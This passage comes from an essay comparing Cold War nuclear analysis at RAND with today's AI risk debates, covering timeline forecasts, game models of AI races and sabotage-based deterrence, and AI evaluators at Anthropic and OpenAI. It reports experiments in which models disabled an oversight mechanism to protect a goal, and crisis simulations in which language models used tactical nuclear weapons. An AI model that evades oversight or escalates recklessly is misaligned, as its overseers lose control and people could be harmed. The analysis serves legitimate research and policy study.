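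These forecast dates drifted later during 2025. Then, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new test. (An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep.) Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2026 scorecard of another set of forecasts, estimates that expert medians for AI of roughly human ability fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, though the definitions vary. The typical AI forecaster has underestimated progress, whereas American estimates of Soviet missiles were far too high for years.

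### How much does AI speed up research?

In the same summer update, the AI Futures Project gave the most weight to a new method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version estimates when uplift will reach the level of an automated coder by assuming that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

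Estimates of current uplift conflict badly. In a METR experiment from February to June 2025, experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI tools. METR began another experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new results were unreliable and probably understated uplift. Anthropic's own staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. The table puts each figure into the same formula, keeping Kokotajlo's doubling time and target.

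| Current uplift | Basis | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second experiment | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's second experiment | 33 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate | 24 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 |

METR's first result was a slowdown, which would give no date because there is no gain to double. That study appeared only after *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project later said in a discussion of the grading that its figure for early 2025 had been too high.

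Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and these may be worth little. METR has also tried to estimate an upper limit on the gains from 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with a coding agent.

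The AI Futures Project found that methods based on uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They wrote that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that Lifland had already seen those from the simple uplift model.

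Kokotajlo knew that Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their own gains. Their reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the first is a median among heavy users and the second a geometric mean. He argued that the growth rate would still be informative unless the exaggeration was growing too. Officials in the Vietnam War reasoned about body counts in the same way, and his argument has the same weakness. If Anthropic's staff always report three times the true gain, the growth rate is correct, but a forecast that starts from their figure is still about eight months too early.

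## Game models of an AI race and of deterrence between AI powers

A government that believes a trend-based forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive must also decide what to do about rivals who may build it first. Several researchers have used game theory to study that decision. Like RAND's mathematicians, they have to invent the payoffs, in this case for outcomes that include human extinction and domination by a foreign power.

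### Teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

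A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by *x*. The gain, *xse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *x*/*n*, when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, and with *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

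The table applies the model's formulas to this case and three others.

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

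The race is more dangerous in every row when both teams know where they stand, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The better team then wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. In the first row the average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third.

The model gives sensible reasons to want less hostility and, in most cases, fewer teams. It cannot show how dangerous a real race would be, because nobody knows how to measure *µ*, and doubling *µ*, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners, lowers the risk in the first column from 50 per cent to zero. In the model, the teams also cannot inspect one another or punish cheating, so the result about knowledge is a poor argument against inspections.

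### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals will not slow down, however bad the possible disaster. In the model, two states are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy it pays the investment cost and wins the prize if the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

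Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, each state loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the loser of the race gets nothing. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 − 10 = −70. The state that lets its rival deploy has an expected payoff of −0.4 × 300 = −120. A state therefore does better by 50 if it deploys first than if it lets its rival deploy, even though it expects a loss either way.

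If the loss from the catastrophe is 3,000 instead, the two figures become −1,150 and −1,200, and the difference is still 50. The loss cancels out because both states suffer it whoever deploys. States deploy at an expected loss when the prize falls in a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". With the original catastrophe, this range runs from about 17 to about 217, and with a loss of 3,000 it runs from about 17 to about 2,017.

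Tan assumes that the first state with AGI would dominate the other and take nearly the whole prize. But in the example, the states would still rush if the loser could expect any share below about 42 per cent, because the gap between winning and losing would be worth more than the investment. Tan proposes treaties to share the gains, which in this example would have to split them almost equally. Another proposal is to make each state post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan admits that nobody could pay the ideal deposit, which is twice the cost of the catastrophe.

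The result depends more heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If the rival would deploy only with probability *p*, waiting is worth −120*p*, and deploying at −70 is better only if *p* is above 58 per cent. With the worse catastrophe, *p* must be above 96 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore deters a state again once it thinks its rival might hold back.

Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND modelled the choice before a race begins. By Tan's account, they found that both sides can settle on restraint if the harm from unsafe AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. The two models differ mainly in whether each government can still influence what the other does.

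A state has a stronger incentive to deploy first if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks its AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, the advantage of deploying first rises from 50 to 120, or to 660 with the more severe catastrophe. The people who most fear a disaster then have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

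### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects that case. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

On these payoffs, each state should race no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the payoffs assigned to racing are too high. A race would raise several largely separate risks, including a takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by the side losing the race. Winning might not lead to domination, and a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

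Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two of the racers' beliefs, that AGI gives a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that if both are true, a race invites war between great powers and a loss of control over the AI. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 turns the table into such a game. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 from holding back and 2.5 from racing; if its rival races, it gets 0 and 2. A state should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. Racing is no longer inevitable, but the two governments would need some way to check on each other.

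### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats where there is too little trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google. The three argue that a state with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could overwhelm its rivals, or endanger them by losing control of the AI. Its rivals will therefore act before it succeeds. They can corrupt the AI's training, attack the project's computers or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this will not try for dominance. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

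Deterrence works only if the threat of sabotage is enough, because actual sabotage would hurt both sides. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other.

For the threat of sabotage to work, a rival must notice the project in time, decide that it has gone too far and stop it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the sabotage works about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>). Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the state that tries for it, a ruined project is worth −20, and restraint is worth 0. The attempt is then worth about 39, so the state goes ahead. To deter it, sabotage needs an 83 per cent chance of success, or about 94 per cent at each step. If failure were worth −1,000,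 as a nuclear war might be, a 9 per cent chance would be enough.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer a similar objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who pointed out that a country loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it. They reply that threats are useful even against a determined rival, because it must spend money protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions, which would justify stronger measures. Stronger measures make failure more damaging but also bring the two sides closer to war.

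Critics doubt that a rival could see enough of a country's AI development for MAIM to work. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might spread their work across many sites or put it underground. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that MAIM's designers underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and that most laboratories have such poor security that foreign spies can get in. They are probably right that the data centres are hard to hide, but a satellite photograph of one reveals little about the AI inside, whereas a photograph of a missile launcher shows roughly what the launcher can do.

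Setting the threshold for an attack is harder. Hendrycks and Khoja propose acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposed red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. AI already does some of the work of AI research, and researchers disagree about how much it helps. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside when human contributions no longer mattered.

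There may also be little time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining one, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This argument has the same weakness as the one from forty years of nuclear peace, since rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid. The example also helps the critics, because Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American warning from a 2018 policy document as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project.

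### Threatening AI projects or protecting them

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr thinks MAIM's threat is not credible at all, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace relied on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Without a clear threshold for striking, each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

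Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on attacking first, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the attacker doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They also say that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race itself, with or without their doctrine. That is a good reply if governments expect one country to leap ahead. Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side absolute power. If he is right, the doctrine would add a new danger.

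In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also borrow from the Cold War but take a different lesson. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's own proposal is similar but adds a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI.

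Like Wohlstetter's recommendation to protect the bombers, this advice has the attraction of not requiring an accurate forecast. But MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable, because a country with a well-protected project can safely bid for dominance. Whether protection is stabilising depends on what the protected thing can do. Nobody could win a war with a few surviving bombers, so protecting them threatened no one very much. A protected data centre might produce an AI that lets its owner dominate every rival, or it might only keep a country's hospitals and banks running during an attack.

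*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

### Is China racing?

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, warned that well-meaning experts might talk their country into a race that its rival had not entered. He cited two precedents. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942. Strategists later pressed for more American missiles because of the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Belfield concluded that nobody should support a sprint to AGI without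 high confidence that a rival is already sprinting. He suggested looking for signs such as leading researchers ceasing to publish, unusual government spending and large new concentrations of computing power.

His precedents show that clever people can make this mistake, but not how often. Belfield also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. Holding back also does not guarantee that a rival will do the same. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest one in history, partly because its leaders assumed the Americans were cheating.

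There is a serious case that China wants AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that in 2025 the government tied the most advanced models to its plans for industry, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. It says Beijing seeks both breakthroughs that give China control of its own general AI and wide use of AI across the economy, and treats the two aims as supporting each other. The heads of the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba speak openly about AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that some Chinese work aims at machines that improve themselves, though by a different route from the American one. China can be a serious competitor without being ahead, and Wildeford and Delaney estimate that it is only about six months behind.

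Other evidence points to a different kind of competition. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing prioritizes long-term development. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, most Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history and compete in other ways. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a strategy of publishing models and charging little for them so that people everywhere adopt them. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

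A government that expected the first AGI to rule the world would have little reason to give its best models away. Publishing them is only moderate evidence that a government doesn't expect this, because a company that is behind may do so to win customers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that the heads of Chinese laboratories felt no official pressure to stop publishing their models. But it mentions reports that Beijing was considering export limits on China's most advanced models. Such limits would be one sign that the government's view had changed.

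Computing power limits how fast China could sprint. The same account calls it a real constraint with "real workarounds". MERICS, a German research institute, says self-reliance in chips is Beijing's top goal and cites a report of up to €60 billion in extra subsidies for chip companies. Brookings puts the AI spending that four American companies have announced for a single year at $650 billion. These figures are not directly comparable, since Chinese companies also spend their own money, but they are not evidence that China is outspending the United States in a crash programme.

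China is competing hard in AI, and some of its leaders want AGI, but the evidence falls short of the confidence Belfield asked for. That could change, as it did with Soviet missiles during the 1960s. The United States has already passed Belfield's example of sprint-level spending, about $84 billion a year, and companies seeking profit have paid for most of it. An American official who accepts his argument can no longer prevent that sprint, but can still refuse to treat fear of China as a reason to skip safety work.

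### Simulated crises between language models

Game models assume that players calculate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken, played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

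Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear weapons. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list of actions.

Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of them it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had relied on that record and predicted a conventional attack. The accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

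The 25 per cent figure measures how often opponents backed down after a model had already made a nuclear threat or attack in a crisis. It cannot count threats that prevented a crisis, so it does not show that nuclear deterrence fails three times out of four. To tell whether the nuclear moves had any effect, one would also have to know how often opponents backed down after conventional moves.

The results are an even weaker guide to how human leaders would behave. The human teams in Schelling's Camp David games would not use nuclear weapons. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same crisis between the United States and China. A model has no family or city to lose. It was also probably trained on Schelling and Kahn, or on much writing about them, so its reasoning about commitment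 and escalation ladders may repeat their theories, and its agreement with them is poor evidence that they are true.

Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. The simulations are more direct evidence about the models themselves, which matters if officials start asking models for advice in a crisis. A model that seems cautious in an open-ended test may behave very differently when it has a deadline. The games can at most suggest ideas about human leaders to check against history, such as whether governments misjudge an opponent most badly when it has long shown restraint and then faces a deadline.

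## Expert communities and closed information, at RAND and in AI

Many of the people most worried about a Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s worked at RAND, read the same secret estimates, and spent much of their free time together. The people who study the dangers of advanced AI also form a small, close community, and a few companies control much of the evidence they need. Such a community can notice a danger long before anyone else, but it can also persist in a mistake for years, because the people best placed to find the mistake share the assumptions behind it.

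### Inside RAND

Ellsberg first came to RAND in the summer of 1958. At his first group discussion he was the youngest person in the room and was supposed to be taking notes, but he offered an opinion. Kahn replied, "You're absolutely wrong." The New York Review of Books recounts that Ellsberg welcomed this "gloves-off" style of debate. In *The Doomsday Machine* he writes that he felt a warm glow and thought he had found a home.

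He worked seventy hours a week that summer, reading secret studies late into the night. The lights in the building stayed on because researchers came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. His starting salary matched the most his father had ever earned. When his former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out, he answered truthfully that he would have done the job for nothing. Bunk quotes him describing himself and his colleagues as "working to save the world". He and Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, did not join RAND's generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect from it.

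Secrecy also shaped the analysts' social lives. At dinner parties, two or three men would gather in a corner to exchange secrets in low voices. After the meal their wives, who had no security clearances, went to the living room while the men talked at the table. Almost no women on the professional staff had clearances. An analyst who began to doubt his colleagues' beliefs therefore had few people outside the group, even in his own family, to discuss his doubts with.

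Ellsberg published this account almost sixty years later, long after he had turned against nuclear planning, and he may have made it starker. But Hounshell, working from archives and interviews, also found that many researchers saw their mission as saving the human race, and that the more strongly they believed this, the more fiercely independent they became.

### What helped and what hurt

RAND's staff liked to call it "a university without students". Researchers belonged to departments much like a university's and published in their own fields, but projects drew people from several departments. Hounshell traces one of RAND's best-known results to this mixing. In 1948 Helmer, a philosopher by training, asked the young economist Kenneth Arrow how game theory could apply to the United States and the Soviet Union, since countries do not value things as people do. Arrow thought economists had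 already dealt with this and agreed to write an explanation. His attempt became *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. A country may therefore have no consistent preferences of the kind game theory requires.

RAND also paid people to attack its main method. In the 1950s several of its economists came to doubt that analysts could foresee technical change well enough to choose the best weapons years ahead. Collbohm encouraged them to study how real weapons had been developed. They concluded that nobody could run research efficiently from the top while also planning production. Their leader, Burton Klein, explained this in *Fortune* in 1958, writing that "technological progress is highly unpredictable".

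This criticism addressed methods more than beliefs about the enemy. Hounshell thinks the view of the Soviet Union as a mortal threat continually shaped which problems the researchers chose and how they approached them. Every member of RAND's 1950s research staff he met during four years of research on RAND praised Leites's book on the Bolshevik rules of conduct. Ellsberg writes that the low missile count of 1961 invalidated virtually all the classified analyses he had read or worked on for years. RAND's analysts had argued bluntly about how to respond to a large Soviet missile force, but they took its size from official estimates they could not check.

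Most of the money also came from one customer, the Air Force, which had its own reasons to fear a large Soviet force. A reviewer of Ellsberg's book in Commonweal calls Armageddon the analysts' obsession "and also their meal ticket". This works better as a point about the institution than about the analysts' motives. Men who turned down a pension because they expected to die are unlikely to have exaggerated the danger to keep their jobs, but sincere people can still owe their funding to the size of a threat. RAND did risk that funding by doing more and more work for McNamara's office that conflicted with the Air Force's views. This alienated the Air Force, and in 1966 RAND decided to branch out into civilian research.

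Secrecy also weakened the mixing of disciplines. After 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physics department, and tighter security eventually cut it off from the rest of the building. RAND still published a great deal. The mathematician Richard Bellman alone had written about 250 papers there by 1962, most of them in open journals. Any competent mathematician could check his proofs, but only people with clearances could check a study of bomber bases or the war plan SIOP-62.

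### Funding and friendships in AI safety

Research on extreme risks from AI began largely outside universities. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to a few groups of the early 2000s, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose members shared an interest in the far future and a preference for settling questions by calculation. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding the field in earnest in 2016 and soon became its main source of grants, giving $330 million by 2023. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024, and discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

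A foundation that gives money because it fears AI may tend to choose researchers who share the fear. It will also have trouble telling whether its grants did any good, because it has no way to measure whether a grant helped prevent human extinction. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental groups, which can measure water quality or carbon dioxide.

Critics have called the field a "near-monoculture", though its members have more in common in their habits and reading than in their conclusions. Two members, Carlsmith and Soares, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5 and 77 per cent respectively. Members also argue openly about the $30 million that their funder, Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI. Some think the grant sped up the technology they fear. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over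 OpenAI's safety work.

The community's personal ties are unusually close. METR hired several of its researchers from the companies whose models it tests. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. According to Transformer, Christiano now leads safety work at the American government's centre for AI standards and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

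Many researchers publish on preprint servers, where papers appear before any review, or on LessWrong, a community forum. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits writers who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that researchers outside universities gave him several reasons for avoiding the usual journals and conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from this community keep reinventing their methods.

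### Talking apes and scheming machines

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that insularity has already affected the evidence on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

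Attempts to teach apes sign language seemed to go very well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than a thousand signs. But the researchers had raised these animals almost as their own children, and they mainly recorded the most impressive moments. Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both.

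The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded every interaction, and when he studied the videos he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sentence of sixteen signs was a request for an orange, repeated without grammar. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: excitement about an astonishing idea, few safeguards against researchers' hopes or fears, too much reliance on anecdotes, and no clear account of what else might explain the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them learn that their developers wanted something different. The models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to protect the original goal. This could be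 scheming or obedience to a forceful instruction, and repeating the test without the instruction helps to separate the two. Suppose a model disabled oversight in 30 of 100 runs with the instruction. Obedience would be a good explanation if that number fell to 1 without the instruction, but a poor one if it fell only to 28.

The comparison has limits, because outsiders could not easily run their own tests on Washoe, but they can run the same test on a public language model thousands of times. Researchers should therefore find mistakes much sooner. Summerfield and colleagues also want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously. They accept that it is possible in principle, since models often find unintended ways to earn rewards in training and the text they learn from contains many examples of human deceit.

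### The defence of a small community

AI safety researchers have good reasons to avoid the slow pace of academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Forum debates can be quick, detailed and open to any reader. The model in *AI 2027* received more outside scrutiny, through public debate, than most of RAND's secret studies did.

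For years, academic reviewers might also have rejected the whole subject. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment, the work of making AI act according to human values, "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic".

Events have supported some of the community's claims. AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, and AI agents can already do harm. METR has published an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The academics who dismissed the subject were wrong to do so. But being right about the pace of progress does not settle whether AI systems will scheme or how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The community still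 needs critics who do not share its views on both questions.

### Closed information at AI companies

Outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on a model that a company has not released. They also depend on the company to tell them how it trains its models and how much those models speed up its research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some of this information private: it could help malicious people or competitors.

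Companies also control what their own researchers publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers mainly for how they would look, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous recollections from one company, but they describe a bias that readers of the published papers could not detect.

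In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access |
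| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own tests of alignment |

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. For METR's first large report, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

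METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore get METR's conclusions and a rough description of the missing evidence, but they can check only part of the reasoning and must trust METR's judgment of the rest.

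Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR does not deserve to be trusted as an independent auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes.

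METR has criticized Anthropic despite their friendly ties. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic again, over the August report. But neither finding would have harmed Anthropic very much, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if METR found something more damaging.

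OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them.

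Apollo Research wants to know whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for a definite answer. If Apollo had not been free to say this, the public might later have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

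### Public and private statements

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is one of the few documents that make it possible to compare what an AI company tells the public with what it believes privately, because METR read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version's claim that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

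The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between Anthropic's full view and its public sentence was far smaller than the one between McNamara's private memoranda on Vietnam and the administration's public confidence, but in both cases the public statements left out the doubt.

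AI leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, whereas nobody in Johnson's cabinet in 1965 publicly warned that the war might be a disaster. In 2023, as Campos and Schiff describe, the heads of the top AI companies signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down.

Transformer is suspicious of such warnings, because company leaders often go on to argue that they must build the technology before someone less responsible does. The warnings can be sincere and still serve the companies. A general statement that AI might kill everyone does a company little harm and may make its product sound impressive. Admitting that its newest model has crossed a warning threshold could delay a release or bring in regulators. Outsiders therefore need private documents more to check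 a company's claims about its own models than to check its warnings about AI in general.

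## How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

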